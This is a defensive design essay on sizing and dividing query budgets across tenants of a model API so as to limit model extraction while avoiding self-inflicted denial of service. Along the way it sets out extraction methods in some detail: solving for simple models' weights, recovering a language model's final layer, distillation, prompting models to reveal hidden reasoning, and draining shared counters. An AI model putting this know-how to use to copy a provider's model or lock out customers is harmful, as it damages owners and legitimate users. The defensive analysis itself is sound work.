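# Dividing query budgets among the users of an AI model to limit model extraction without denial of service

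## What a query budget protects and who shares it

Model extraction means copying a machine-learning model, or recovering part of it, from its answers to queries. The target is usually a model that a company keeps on its own servers and offers to customers through an API, an interface that lets their software send inputs and receive outputs. Customers never get the weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves, but someone with enough outputs can train a second model that behaves much like the first. Providers therefore limit how much anyone may ask. One such limit is a query budget, which caps the total that a user or group may draw from a model over a stated period. The provider may measure that total in queries, in tokens (the fragments of words that language models process) or by estimating how much the answers reveal.

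A provider with many customers also has to decide who shares the budget. A single budget for all users caps how much any group of them can extract, but one heavy user can exhaust it and lock out the rest. Giving each user a separate budget prevents this, but an attacker with many accounts can combine their budgets.

### From queries to a copy

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, break the process into three phases. The attacker writes or collects inputs, submits them and records the outputs, and then trains a model on the recorded pairs. In symbols, an attacker who sends N inputs x₁, …, x_N to a target model M ends up with the dataset

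D = {(xᵢ, M(xᵢ)) : i = 1, …, N}

and looks for the copy M′ that makes the sum of ℓ(M′(xᵢ), M(xᵢ)) over all N pairs as small as possible. The loss function ℓ is a number that grows as the copy's output departs from the target's.

This procedure requires no knowledge of M's internals, and it saves the attacker the cost of good answers to learn from. A firm building a model to read chest scans needs a specialist's verdict on each training scan, which is expensive. If the firm has unlabelled scans and an account with an existing diagnostic service, it can get each verdict for the price of a query. Some services also return confidence scores or probability distributions. These make the attack more effective because each answer carries more information, according to a companion survey, *A Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Distributed Computing Environments* (Zhao, Li and colleagues,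 2025).

With language models, attackers can use answers in more ways. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from a Washington think tank, describes developers who prompt a stronger model to write training examples, filter errors out of existing data, or grade the work of the model being trained. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and much of it is legitimate. Developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models, and OpenAI, according to CNAS, offers business customers tools for it. Distillation is extraction when the model's owner has not given permission.

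### What the owner stands to lose

RAND's *Model Extraction*, an entry in the security guide by Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues (2026), describes the attack as systematically querying a model to train a clone, or "surrogate". Without limits on the API, an attacker can collect thousands of input-output pairs from a language model and train a copy at a fraction of the original cost. RAND rates the difficulty low to moderate where the owner has no access controls or query limits, and higher for models with complex outputs. It rates the consequences high because the owner may lose intellectual property, revenue and a competitive lead, and attackers can privately search the copy for weaknesses before attacking the original. These ratings are expert judgements rather than measurements, but they are consistent with how the attack works.

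Developers of the largest models also make a safety argument. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that a copy may reproduce a model's capabilities without its safety measures. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* adds that a model trained on many harmless answers about coding and defensive security may pick up skills that are also useful in an attack. If so, refusing dangerous requests does not solve the problem, because the useful training data may be in answers the provider is willing to give.

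All these companies sell access to models and have a commercial reason to stress the danger. Their governments share the concern, and NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) says that copiers develop models faster and spend less on training. It is harder to establish how much a copier gains. CNAS, which favours strong countermeasures, concedes that measuring the gain directly would require training the same model twice, with and without the extracted data, and that outside analysts have access to none of what this requires.

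A model's owner cannot count on the courts to compensate for a weak technical limit. Tiwari (2026), writing about American law in *Learning or Extraction?*, observes that a competitor can pay for access, hold valid accounts, stay within the rate limits and still extract what makes a model valuable. Terms of service that forbid training rival models bind the customer who accepted them, but may not bind a company that buys the answers from that customer.

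### Why ordinary queries look the same

Extraction queries are often hard to recognise, so a provider cannot simply block them and leave everybody else unlimited. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives a typical prompt, which asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, and acknowledges that it "may seem benign on its own". Anthropic's investigators recognised the pattern only when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. The Frontier Model Forum says that people also use every extraction method in its brief for benign reasons.

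Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, assembled a pool of 100,000 extraction queries, 80% of them from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. They then ran three detectors over batches of 50 queries. Two of the detectors recognised an attack that builds its own templates and follow-up questions, but when the attacker only drew queries from the pool, the traffic was largely indistinguishable from ordinary use.

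In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) got better results with one of the same detection methods when they tested it on windows of 1,500 queries. The method compares the spread of meanings in incoming traffic with that in past ordinary traffic. It flagged every window made up entirely of attack queries and raised false alarms on 0.3% of benign windows. It also flagged 93.7% of windows in which a tenth of the queries were attacks, and 59.0% when the share was a twentieth. The windows were thirty times as long as in the benchmark, and the attack queries came from more distinctive sources, such as medical questions and encyclopaedia text. Either difference could explain the better results.

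A provider can sometimes spot extraction in bulk traffic, but should not expect to sort individual queries by intent. A query budget doesn't require this, because it counts every query regardless of purpose. That makes it effective against a patient, well-disguised attacker, but it also means that an honest customer's query uses up as much of the budget as an attacker's.

### Budgets, rate limits and two ways to lose service

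A rate limit caps use per short interval and resets when the interval ends. Writers on extraction do not always distinguish it from a query budget. The distributed-computing survey by Zhao and colleagues uses "query budget" both for the total number of queries an attacker can make, which is a constraint on the attacker like money or time, and for the number the model's owner allows in a time window, which is a rule the owner sets. From here on, the term means the owner's cap on the total number of queries.

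Suppose a provider limits each account to 60 queries a minute. An account that queries constantly at this limit sends 86,400 queries a day and passes one million on the twelfth day. To keep that account below one million for 180 days with a rate limit alone, the provider would have to allow no more than three queries a minute. A hospital that submits 200 scans in half an hour on an ordinary morning needs nearly seven queries a minute, so the provider would refuse some of them even though the hospital's total is small. A query budget allows such bursts and still limits the total. The budget has to cover a long period, however, because an attacker keeps the answers already collected. If the budget refills every month, an attacker can use six allowances in six months.

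The two limits also relate to different kinds of denial of service, meaning any condition that keeps legitimate users from using a system. In the familiar kind, someone sends more traffic than the machines can handle, so responses slow down or stop. The operators see the load on their dashboards and can add capacity or throttle the sender. A rate limit is a sensible tool against this kind.

Adopting a query budget creates a second risk, because exhausting the budget denies service to customers without any flood of traffic. The service refuses their queries even if its servers are nearly idle, so adding servers does not help, and a monitor that tracks only processor load will not detect the problem. Service resumes when the budget refills or someone with authority raises it. In a hospital, refused queries could well do more harm than a copied model, which is a reason to design the budget to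 keep the service available to customers as well as to limit attackers.

### Tenants, principals and coalitions

A tenant is a customer that shares the service with others and has its own account or organisation. A principal is the person or organisation responsible for the queries. A provider can identify the tenant from its billing records, but it often has to infer the principal.

In simple cases, each principal has one account, as when a hospital signs a single contract and uses a single account. But a company can open accounts under several names, and in an extreme case, Anthropic reports a proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Principals can also share an account. CNAS describes routing services that give many software developers a single entry point to models from several companies, so one account may carry the queries of many unrelated principals.

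A coalition is a set of accounts whose answers somebody pools, whether one principal controls them all or several cooperate. The same 100,000 answers train an equally good copy of the model whether they came from one account or fifty. A per-account limit therefore does little on its own to restrict extraction by a coalition, which can collect more answers by adding accounts.

### The design problem

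Call the number of queries that yields a copy good enough to matter the extraction threshold, Q*. The designer of a budget wants to achieve the following together:

- **Bounded extraction.** No coalition that the owner means to guard against can draw Q* queries over the period.
- **Isolation.** One tenant's use cannot reduce another's guaranteed share, the part of the total that belongs to that tenant alone.
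- **Normal service.** Each tenant's guaranteed share covers its ordinary demand.

Sometimes these aims are compatible and sometimes they are not, and simple arithmetic settles which. Write dᵢ for the normal demand of tenant i over the period and gᵢ for its guaranteed share. Normal service requires gᵢ ≥ dᵢ for every tenant. If the owner fears a coalition of all tenants, the shares must also add up to less than Q*. Together these give

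Σdᵢ ≤ Σgᵢ < Q*.

The aims can all be met only if the whole customer base normally asks fewer than Q* queries. If customers normally ask more, giving up isolation does not help, because a shared limit below Q* would still block the excess queries. The owner must then either refuse some ordinary queries or protect only against smaller coalitions.

Two invented examples fall on either side of that line. Both assume Q* = 1,000,000 queries and a model that stays in service for 180 days. Example A is a diagnostic model that 20 hospitals use, and Example B is a public language-model service with 2,000 tenants. All the figures are assumed or calculated from assumptions.

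| | Example A (invented) | Example B (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Tenants | 20 | 2,000 |
| Normal demand per tenant per day | 200 | 500 |
| Normal demand per tenant over 180 days | 36,000 | 90,000 |
| Normal demand of all tenants over 180 days | 720,000 | 180,000,000 |
| Total demand compared with Q* | 72% | 180 times |

In Example A, the owner can meet every hospital's needs and stay 280,000 queries below the threshold, even if all 20 hospitals pool their answers. The owner still has to divide the total so that no hospital can use another's share.

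Example B has no such solution. Its tenants send one million queries on an ordinary day, so a total budget below Q* would run out within the first day of a 180-day service life. If the owner instead lets each tenant send its normal 90,000 queries, eleven tenants can send 990,000, just under Q*. An attacker with twelve ordinary-looking accounts could therefore reach Q* without exceeding normal use on any of them. For such a service, how well the owner can tell which accounts belong to the same principal matters more than how it divides the total.

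A single Q* is a simplification, which the next section examines, because the number of queries alone does not determine the quality of a copy. In the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, the simplest attack produced copies with about the same accuracy from 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries, but the copies made from 10,000 queries gave answers that resembled the target's much less. The copies started from a capable language model, so these counts don't indicate how many queries a copier would need when starting from scratch.

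Several fields each address part of the question of how to divide a query budget among users. Researchers who work on extraction study how many queries an attack takes and how to detect or weaken it, but not how to divide the queries. For instance, the rate-limit formula in the distributed-computing survey by Zhao and colleagues has one allowance and no term for individual customers. Economists and computer scientists have studied how to share a scarce resource fairly, but usually without an adversary who pools what the parties receive. Privacy researchers divide a common budget among analysts, but to protect the data rather than the model. A designer has to combine results from these fields and check whether the assumptions behind each result still hold in the new setting.

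## Estimate how many queries a copy needs and choose what to count

The calculation for the 20 hospitals assumed that an attacker needs one million queries. If the true figure were 500,000, the hospitals would exceed it in ordinary use, and no division of the budget would meet all three aims. Q* can be a few hundred queries or many millions, depending on what the attacker wants to copy, what each answer contains and how capable the copy is before the attack. The Frontier Model Forum adds that the result depends on how much computing power the attacker has for training. An owner therefore has to estimate Q* for a particular kind of copy, using the answers that its own service returns.

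### Exact copies of simple models

Some of the lowest counts come from an early study by Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. One of their targets was logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no questions. It takes a list x of d numbers describing a case and returns the probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·x + β))),

where w is a list of d weights and β is a constant. Taking the logarithm of the odds turns this into

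ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β.

Each answer then gives the attacker one linear equation in d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 random queries almost always determine the whole model. An attacker needs only 101 queries to copy a model with 100 inputs.

The researchers trained models in their own accounts at Amazon and BigML and extracted them through the prediction interface. Extracting two logistic regression models at Amazon took 650 and 1,485 queries. Extracting two BigML decision trees, which sort cases through a series of simple tests, took 1,150 and 4,013. The slowest attack took 35 minutes, and every copy matched its target's output on all the inputs they tried.

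These attacks relied on the confidence values returned with each prediction. When the target gave only a label, such as "spam", the attackers needed up to 100 times as many queries, though their copies still matched several kinds of model on more than 99% of possible inputs. An owner who turns on confidence values may therefore cut Q* by a factor of 100 while the budget stays the same. For a small logistic regression model that returns these values, no budget is both useful to customers and safe, so the owner has to remove them before a limit can work.

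### One layer of a language model

Large language models have far too many weights for an attacker to solve for them all in this way, but the last step of their calculation is simple. The model condenses the text so far into a list u of h numbers and multiplies it by a table W, which gives a score for each of the V tokens in its vocabulary:

s = Wu.

Because V is much larger than h, the lists of scores can vary in only h independent directions. An attacker who collects slightly more than h complete lists can find h by noticing when new lists stop adding directions, and can recover W up to a change of coordinates. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this structure to recover the final layer of commercial models.

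The number of requests depends on how many scores the service reveals in each answer. Suppose, for illustration, that h = 2,000 and V = 50,000. If every answer contained all 50,000 scores, the attack would take slightly more than 2,000 requests. If each answer contained only five scores, for tokens of the caller's choice, one complete list would take 10,000 requests and the attack about 20 million. Either way, the attacker recovers only one layer, which cannot produce text by itself. An owner might reasonably block this attack by restricting the scores, and base Q* on the threat of a copy that does useful work.

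### A working copy of a classifier

A competitor usually needs only a model that gives the same answers as the original most of the time, rather than the exact weights, so the number of queries depends on how often the two must agree. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack on Regression Models with High-Dimensional Gaussian Mechanism*, copied three small classifiers whose owner had added random errors to some of the answers. Their attack sends each query many times and averages the results. This works, but slowly, because halving the remaining noise takes four times as many repetitions. The table gives the similarity between copy and original on three public datasets, where 1.00 would be a perfect match.

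| Queries | Mushroom | Iris | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| 5,000 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| 10,000 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 15,000 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 20,000 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

An owner who considers a similarity of 0.80 dangerous would set Q* between 5,000 and 10,000 for the mushroom classifier and between 1,000 and 5,000 for the other two. The researchers also attacked linear regression models that had no added noise, and these copies hardly improved with more queries. On one dataset, the error was 0.014 at the first measurement, after 1,000 queries, and 0.013 after 20,000.

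### A skill taught to a trained model

An existing language model can already read, write and calculate, so improving it may take few examples. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained such a model to reason with about 1,000 reasoning traces, which are records of the intermediate steps towards an answer. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) quotes the developers of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 as collecting "thousands" of examples to start fine-tuning their base model, which means training it further on selected examples.

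The figure of 1,000 examples is not a general estimate for copying a skill. In *Compress-Distill*, Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) worked with about 283,000 correct traces from each of two teacher models, the models whose outputs a student learns from. Researchers also disagree about how much of a student's improvement comes from the traces. *Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary* notes conflicting results on whether distillation or reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, improves reasoning more. Collecting 1,000 training examples can also take more than 1,000 queries, because an attacker discards wrong or uninformative answers. Still, an owner who wants to prevent this kind of copying cannot rule out a Q* in the low thousands.

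A threshold of 1,000 would make a query budget nearly useless against this kind of copying. The 20 hospitals would have to share fewer than 1,000 queries over 180 days, or at most 49 each, when each normally sends 200 a day. The public service with 2,000 tenants could not allow each tenant even one query. Looser rules would not help much, because one tenant sending its usual 500 queries a day would reach the threshold on the second day.

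The owner can instead try to make each answer less useful for training. *DistillGuard* tested such defences with a 14-billion-parameter teacher and a 7-billion-parameter student from the same family of models. Paraphrasing the teacher's answers barely lowered the student's performance. Removing the reasoning from the answers reduced the student's mathematics score from 67.8% without a defence to 31.4%. The attacker in the study made no effort to get around the defences.

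OpenAI described a similar comparison in November 2026. It started each training run from the same pretrained student. In the baseline, the student learned from the final responses, reasoning summaries and software tool interactions that customers can normally see. OpenAI then tested what the student gained from the teacher's exact reasoning traces. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*, students with the exact traces generally did better on cybersecurity benchmarks after supervised fine-tuning. The Spanish news outlet OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) adds that after further training they stayed ahead only with the most computing power tested, and that the student trained on visible outputs did better with less.

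Hiding the reasoning therefore seems worthwhile, but a student model can still learn a good deal from visible answers and summaries. The effect in OpenAI's study could be smaller because the summaries preserve some of what the full trace contains. An owner who hides reasoning still needs to estimate Q* for the visible answers.

The hidden traces have a Q* too, because attackers try to trick models into revealing them. In OpenAI's automated tests, attempts to recover the reasoning behind an earlier prompt succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. If each success gives one usable trace, collecting 1,000 would take about 1,850 attempts against the older model and 500,000 against the newer one. But attackers can choose an easier route. OKDIARIO reports that attacks on the reasoning behind the current request still succeeded 0.9%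 of the time against the newer model, so 1,000 traces would take about 111,000 attempts. Better safeguards can thus raise Q* sixtyfold, more than most owners could gain by tightening a budget, though a new method of attack could suddenly lower it again.

### From a learning curve to a ceiling

The quality of a copy usually rises gradually, except when an attacker can solve for exact weights. Early answers cover the common cases, and later ones increasingly repeat what the attacker already knows. Suppose, for example, that a model approves every application that scores above a secret cut-off between 0 and 1. After N random queries, the attacker knows that the cut-off lies between the highest refused score and the lowest approved one. That gap averages about 2/(N + 1), so 1,000 queries narrow it to roughly 0.2% of the range, and the next 1,000 narrow it only to about 0.1%. An attacker who always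 queries the middle of the gap halves it each time and gets it below 0.1% with ten queries.

A copy usually improves gradually as the attacker makes more queries, so a budget just below Q* still allows a copy just below the standard the owner was worried about. Setting a query limit therefore means deciding the best copy the owner will let someone have.

The owner needs a way to measure the copy's quality. Tramèr and colleagues use test error, the share of realistic inputs on which the copy and the original disagree, and uniform error, the same share for inputs drawn evenly from all possible inputs. A rival selling a substitute cares mainly about test error, while an attacker looking for odd inputs that fool a spam filter may care more about uniform error. For a language model, the owner can use scores on tasks that matter commercially or for safety.

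The owner can then attack its own model, which takes only computing time. It trains copies from, say, 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 answers, with several methods and several starting models, and plots the quality of each copy against the number of answers. A real attacker keeps its best attempt, so the best result at each point matters more than the average. Results also vary between runs, so a dip in quality is not evidence of protection. In the data from Li and colleagues, the iris copy fell from 0.88 to 0.84 between 10,000 and 15,000 queries before recovering.

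Let N₀ be the largest tested number of queries at which every copy stayed below the chosen quality. The working ceiling is

C = N₀ / m,

where m is a safety margin greater than 1. With a limit of 0.80 on similarity, N₀ is 5,000 for the mushroom classifier, and a margin of 2 gives a ceiling of 2,500. The margin has to cover attackers who choose better queries, start from a better model or already have data from elsewhere. *The Distillation Game* gives a reason to be generous. Its experiments compared ordinary students with adaptive ones that gave more weight to the most valuable examples, and on two sets of mathematics problems the adaptive students recovered substantially more of the teacher's capability despite the best available defences. Nobody has shown that 2, or any other number, is enough in general.

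Even a modest margin can rule out a design. In the hospital example, customers normally send 720,000 queries and Q* is one million, so the largest margin that leaves normal service intact is just under 1.39. A margin of 2 lowers the ceiling to 500,000 queries. The owner can then no longer guard against all 20 hospitals pooling their answers, but it can still guard against any 13, who would have 468,000 answers in total.

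### Counting requests or tokens

Queries are not equal units, although the discussion so far treats them that way. A provider can most easily count requests, meaning calls to the API, but the prediction services that Tramèr and colleagues examined accepted batches of inputs in a single call. If each call uses one unit of the budget, an attacker can send 1,000 inputs using one unit, while an honest customer whose software sends each input separately uses 1,000 units for the same number. For a classifier, the provider can fix this by counting the inputs it answers, however the customer batches them.

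Some inputs reveal more about a model than others, and a count of inputs doesn't measure the difference. Xian, Hong and Ding (2022) point out in *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* that queries spread evenly across both sides of a classifier's decision boundary tell someone copying the model much more than queries that fall mostly on one side. Counting is even harder for language models, because one prompt can ask for a hundred exercises with worked solutions.

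Counting tokens deals with that trick, since a hundred solutions take about a hundred times as many tokens as one. It also matches how providers commonly charge for language models. It makes sense to count output tokens separately from input tokens, because the copier trains mainly on the outputs and an honest customer may need to submit very long documents. Counting reasoning tokens that the provider hides would use up customers' budgets on text they never receive.

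However, the length of a response is a poor guide to its training value. Griot and colleagues used other models to shorten reasoning traces after the teacher had written them, which cut the tokens needed for training to 12–30% of the original. If an attacker could get the target to write the short version directly, a budget based on full traces would allow roughly three to eight times as many examples. An attacker can also ask the model to grade a student model's work, which yields a training signal from a one-word answer. A publisher that has the model translate whole books would use up a very large allowance without trying to copy the model.

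For language models, the best simple option is to cap both answers and output tokens, and to stop serving a customer who reaches either cap. The answer cap stops an attacker who asks for thousands of short verdicts, and the token cap stops one who packs hundreds of examples into each prompt. Neither singles out an attacker who sends a normal number of normal-looking queries, so both caps still have to be low enough to limit what that attacker can extract.

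### Estimating leakage

A more ambitious approach is to count how much the answers reveal about the model. *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* (Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2018) proposed a monitor that estimates how much of the model each user's queries and answers give away. It uses a decision tree as a stand-in for the copy and measures information gain, the reduction in uncertainty about the model's answers. It warns the owner when the estimate passes a set level.

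Yan, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack*, object that a decision tree is a poor stand-in for a complex model and takes a lot of computation. Their own monitor compares queries directly with the model's training data. For a query and its answer, together written u, the estimated leakage is

I(u) = corr(D, u) × I(D) − corr(Q, u) × I(Q).

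Here D is the training data, Q is the record of earlier queries and answers, corr is a measure of correlation, and I(D) and I(Q) are the amounts of information in D and Q. The first term estimates how much of the training data the new query-answer pair reflects, and the second subtracts what earlier pairs had already revealed. The monitor adds up the results for each class of answer, divides each sum by the total information in that class, and combines the classes into one percentage.

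Yan and colleagues tested both monitors on a spam filter with 46 input features. The attacker repeated each of 47 different queries r times to average out any noise, so the query totals in the table are r × 47.

| Repetitions | Queries | Copy's actual agreement with the model | Estimate by Yan and colleagues' monitor | Estimate by Kesarwani and colleagues' monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 799 | 69.90% | 60.74% | 29.47% |
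| 36 | 1,692 | 89.94% | 82.38% | 60.04% |

An owner who wanted a warning when the copy agreed with the original 60% of the time would have received it from the newer monitor after 799 queries, when agreement was already 70%. The older monitor would not have issued a warning until agreement reached 90%. Both monitors underestimated agreement, so their warnings would have come too late. An owner who uses either estimate as a budget should set the limit well below the level of agreement they want to prevent.

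The same researchers also use the estimate to decide how much noise to add to each answer. They borrow a parameter called ε from differential privacy, a mathematical method for limiting what answers reveal about the data behind them. A smaller ε means more noise. If Lᵢ is the leakage before answer i, L_t the most the owner will tolerate and ε the total allowance, the noise setting for that answer is

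εᵢ = √(p × (L_t − Lᵢ)), with p = 9ε² / (4L_t³).

The constant p is chosen so that the area under the curve from zero leakage to L_t equals ε. In the paper's example, L_t is 10 and ε is 20/3, so p is 0.1. The next table applies these values to an existing defence that Yan and colleagues build on. This defence randomly flips yes-or-no answers for inputs near the decision boundary. The last column is calculated from the defence's formula for the probability of keeping the true answer, 1/2 + √(e^(2εᵢ) − 1) / (2 + 2e^εᵢ).

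| Leakage so far | εᵢ | Chance of a true answer near the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 84% |
| 5 | 0.71 | 79% |
| 9 | 0.32 | 70% |
| 10 | 0 | 50% |

Answers get worse slowly at first and then quickly, until they are no better than a coin toss. In the full algorithm, ε is the remaining allowance, so the noise grows faster than in the table.

In the experiments, repeated queries defeated fixed noise and produced copies that agreed with the target more than 80% of the time on all four datasets. With the adjustable noise, agreement stayed between 50% and 60%. Honest users also receive noisy answers, which makes the service less accurate for them. After 20,000 queries, its accuracy ranged from about 84% to 96%, depending on how much leakage the owner allowed. The researchers say that their method mostly slows an attack down and that it works less well on models with many inputs. Their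 largest dataset had 8,124 records and 112 features, so the results provide little evidence about language models.

Xian and colleagues give a theoretical reason for caution. For defences that randomly flip answers in a fixed region, they found conditions under which the copier is exactly as accurate as honest users, so lowering the copier's accuracy lowers customers' accuracy by the same amount. In one of their simulations with a different kind of distortion, customers received correct answers 86% of the time, while the copy matched the undistorted model 92% of the time because training smoothed out the errors. The much larger gap that Yan and colleagues report may come from noise that grows as the attack proceeds, which Xian and colleagues' analysis does not cover.

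Leakage estimates can also be wrong about which customers are extracting the model. A monitor that scores queries by their resemblance to the training data could give random inputs a low score, even though they are enough to determine every weight in a logistic regression model. The same monitor would make a hospital whose patients happen to resemble the training population appear to be learning a lot from routine work. A monitor that gives novel queries high scores would do the same to a referral centre that sees many rare conditions, because the centre's queries reach parts of the model that other customers never use. Customers also can't plan their usage if how much of their budget a query uses depends on a calculation they can't see.

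For these reasons, a leakage estimate is more useful as a warning than as the unit in a customer's contract. The provider can use it to decide which accounts to review, or how much computation a caller must perform before receiving an answer. In the contract, the provider should promise a number of answers or tokens, which both sides can check.

### Budgets that refill

Whatever the unit, the owner has to decide whether the allowance returns. Suppose an attacker controls k accounts and the limit lets each send r queries a day. The attack reaches the threshold after

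T = Q* / (k × r) days.

If a copy needs one million queries (Q*) and each account is limited to 500 a day (r), an attacker with one account needs 2,000 days, which is longer than the model is likely to stay in service. With 20 accounts the attack takes 100 days, and with 200 it takes 10. The limit only delays the attack, and each extra account shortens the delay.

Real campaigns use so many accounts that each one needs to send only a few requests a day. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* describes 16,000 extraction requests to OpenAI over two days in July 2026 from more than 4,000 users, or about two per user per day. The article also cites a ten-day period in which, according to Anthropic, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, or fewer than six per account per day. No provider could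 set a daily limit per account low enough to affect either campaign. At the first campaign's overall rate, a coalition would collect 1,000 answers in three hours and one million in 125 days. At the second's, it would take 48 minutes and 33 days. OpenAI was not sure that a single actor was responsible for the requests it saw, and said that the requests had not necessarily succeeded. Moonshot denied in July that it had created its Kimi K3 model by distillation.

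Delaying extraction is enough if the delay lasts until the model is retired. For a model in service for H days, a refilling limit therefore works if k × r × H is less than Q*. But a daily limit, like a per-minute limit, has to leave room for busy periods. If each of the 20 hospitals sometimes needs 400 queries a day, double its average, a daily limit of 400 allows the group 1.44 million queries over 180 days, well above the threshold. A lifetime budget of 36,000 queries per hospital allows the same busy days but caps the total at 720,000. The daily limit can also stay in place, so that someone with a stolen password cannot use the whole budget in an afternoon.

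Lifetime budgets create a different problem for honest customers, who can run out of queries before their service ends. A hospital that grows by 10% and sends 220 queries a day will run out on day 164, more than two weeks early. The owner needs a reserve for such cases and has to count it towards the ceiling from the start. Lifetime budgets don't stop large networks of accounts either. To keep 5,380 accounts below one million answers in total, the owner could allow each only 185 queries for the entire life of the model. Under a lifetime budget, an attacker who wants more answers has to obtain more accounts instead of waiting, which is an improvement only if accounts are hard to obtain.

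Lifetime caps may also help in court. Tiwari discusses *Compulife v. Newman*, an American case in which the defendants scraped 43 million insurance quotes from a public website. Anyone could look up an individual quote, but the appeals court held that it could be improper to use a bot to collect more quotes than anyone could feasibly collect by hand. It is still unclear whether the same reasoning applies to a copier who stays within a provider's express permission. A daily limit that allows one million queries over six months arguably gives that permission, whereas a lifetime cap sets a total that the customer agreed not to exceed.

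The owner should count queries over the lifetime of the copied capability, which can be longer than that of a product version. If an updated version behaves much like the old one, the answers an attacker has already saved are still good training data, so the owner should carry the count forward.

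## How a shared total lets one tenant shut out the rest

The simplest way to enforce a ceiling is to keep one counter for the whole service. Suppose the owner of the diagnostic model in Example A allows 900,000 queries in total over the model's 180 days in service. That is 100,000 below the assumed Q* of one million and 180,000 more than the 20 hospitals normally send.

When a request arrives, the service checks the caller's key (the secret code that identifies an account) and reads the shared counter. If the counter is below 900,000, the service answers and adds one to it. Otherwise it refuses. The service uses the key to determine whom to bill, but not to decide whether the limit has been reached. Once the counter reaches 900,000, the service refuses a hospital that has sent 50 queries since the launch just as it refuses one that has sent 500,000.

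A shared budget works while every hospital sends roughly as many queries as the owner expected. But the owner hasn't reserved any queries for individual hospitals, so any one of the 20 can leave too few for the other 19. In a drain attack, someone uses up the shared budget so that the service refuses the other tenants' queries.

### Who empties the counter

An attacker who wants to shut out the other tenants needs one valid account and very little skill. The queries can be short and repetitive, because the attacker doesn't need the answers. The main deterrent is the price of the queries, but an attacker with a stolen key avoids it because the bill goes to the key's owner.

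A similar attack in cloud computing is called denial of wallet. *Detection of Compromised Functions in a Serverless Cloud Environment* (2024) describes attackers who inflate a customer's use of computing resources until it exceeds the budget an administrator has set. The customer can restore service by paying more. The owner of a query budget has a harder decision, because the budget exists to limit how many of the model's answers users receive, and they have already received that many.

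A tenant can use up the shared total by accident. A hospital's archiving script might fail to record that it has processed a scan and submit the same scan all night. Software agents, which call a model repeatedly to complete a task, make such accidents more likely. The security firm Citadelo notes in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) that agent systems can turn one request into many further operations.

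Someone trying to copy the model uses up the budget as a side effect. The ceiling would stop that person at 900,000 answers, short of Q*, but the hospitals would still lose their service.

### A long outage or a cheap one

Suppose one key sends ten queries a second and the other hospitals' traffic is negligible. The key uses up the lifetime budget in 25 hours. The other 19 hospitals then have no service for almost 179 days.

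The owner could divide the same total into daily ceilings of 5,000. Queries from the key could then use up each day's budget in 8 minutes 20 seconds. The table adds an hourly ceiling for comparison, and all its figures are calculated from the example.

| Shared ceiling | Time to empty it | Outage after one drain | Queries needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900,000 in 180 days | 25 hours | Almost 179 days | 900,000 |
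| 5,000 a day | 8 min 20 s | The rest of the day | 5,000 |
| 208 an hour | 21 seconds | The rest of the hour | 208 |

Keeping the hospitals out for the whole 180 days takes about 900,000 queries under any of these ceilings, but the first outage takes far fewer queries when the window is shorter. An attacker who can send only 5,000 queries would barely reduce a lifetime budget, but under a daily ceiling could close the service for a day of their choice.

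The owner also has less time to react under the daily ceiling. Under the lifetime ceiling, the key can run for five hours before it uses up the 180,000 spare queries and starts taking those the other hospitals will need. Under the daily ceiling, it uses up the 1,000 spare queries in 100 seconds, which is too short for a human operator to notice an alert, identify the key and revoke it.

The hospitals recover faster under a daily ceiling than under a lifetime one. If the owner revokes the key in the afternoon, they have a full budget again the next morning. Under a lifetime ceiling, revoking the key restores none of the spent budget. The owner could raise the ceiling, but whoever held the key may have kept 900,000 answers and would need only 100,000 more to reach Q*. A daily ceiling is therefore better for accidents and for stolen keys that the owner can revoke. Against an attacker who keeps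 obtaining new keys, it mostly replaces one long outage with a series of shorter ones.

Daily ceilings also cause refusals when nobody has done anything wrong. If six hospitals each send 400 queries and the other 14 send their usual 200, the total is 5,200. An hourly ceiling is worse, since two hospitals that each submit 200 scans in the same hour need almost twice the allowance. *Big Bird* (2025), which presents a design for sharing a privacy budget among websites, discusses a similar problem with limiting how much of the budget sites could spend in a short period. A site could still drain the budget gradually through a tab that a user leaves open, and a tight limit would hurt small advertisers that legitimately spend their budgets in bursts.

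An ordinary rate limit on each account delays the lockout but doesn't prevent it. At 60 queries a minute, the key would need about ten days to empty the lifetime budget instead of 25 hours, and the owner would have about two days to act before the spare queries run out. The same key would still empty a daily budget of 5,000 queries in under an hour and a half.

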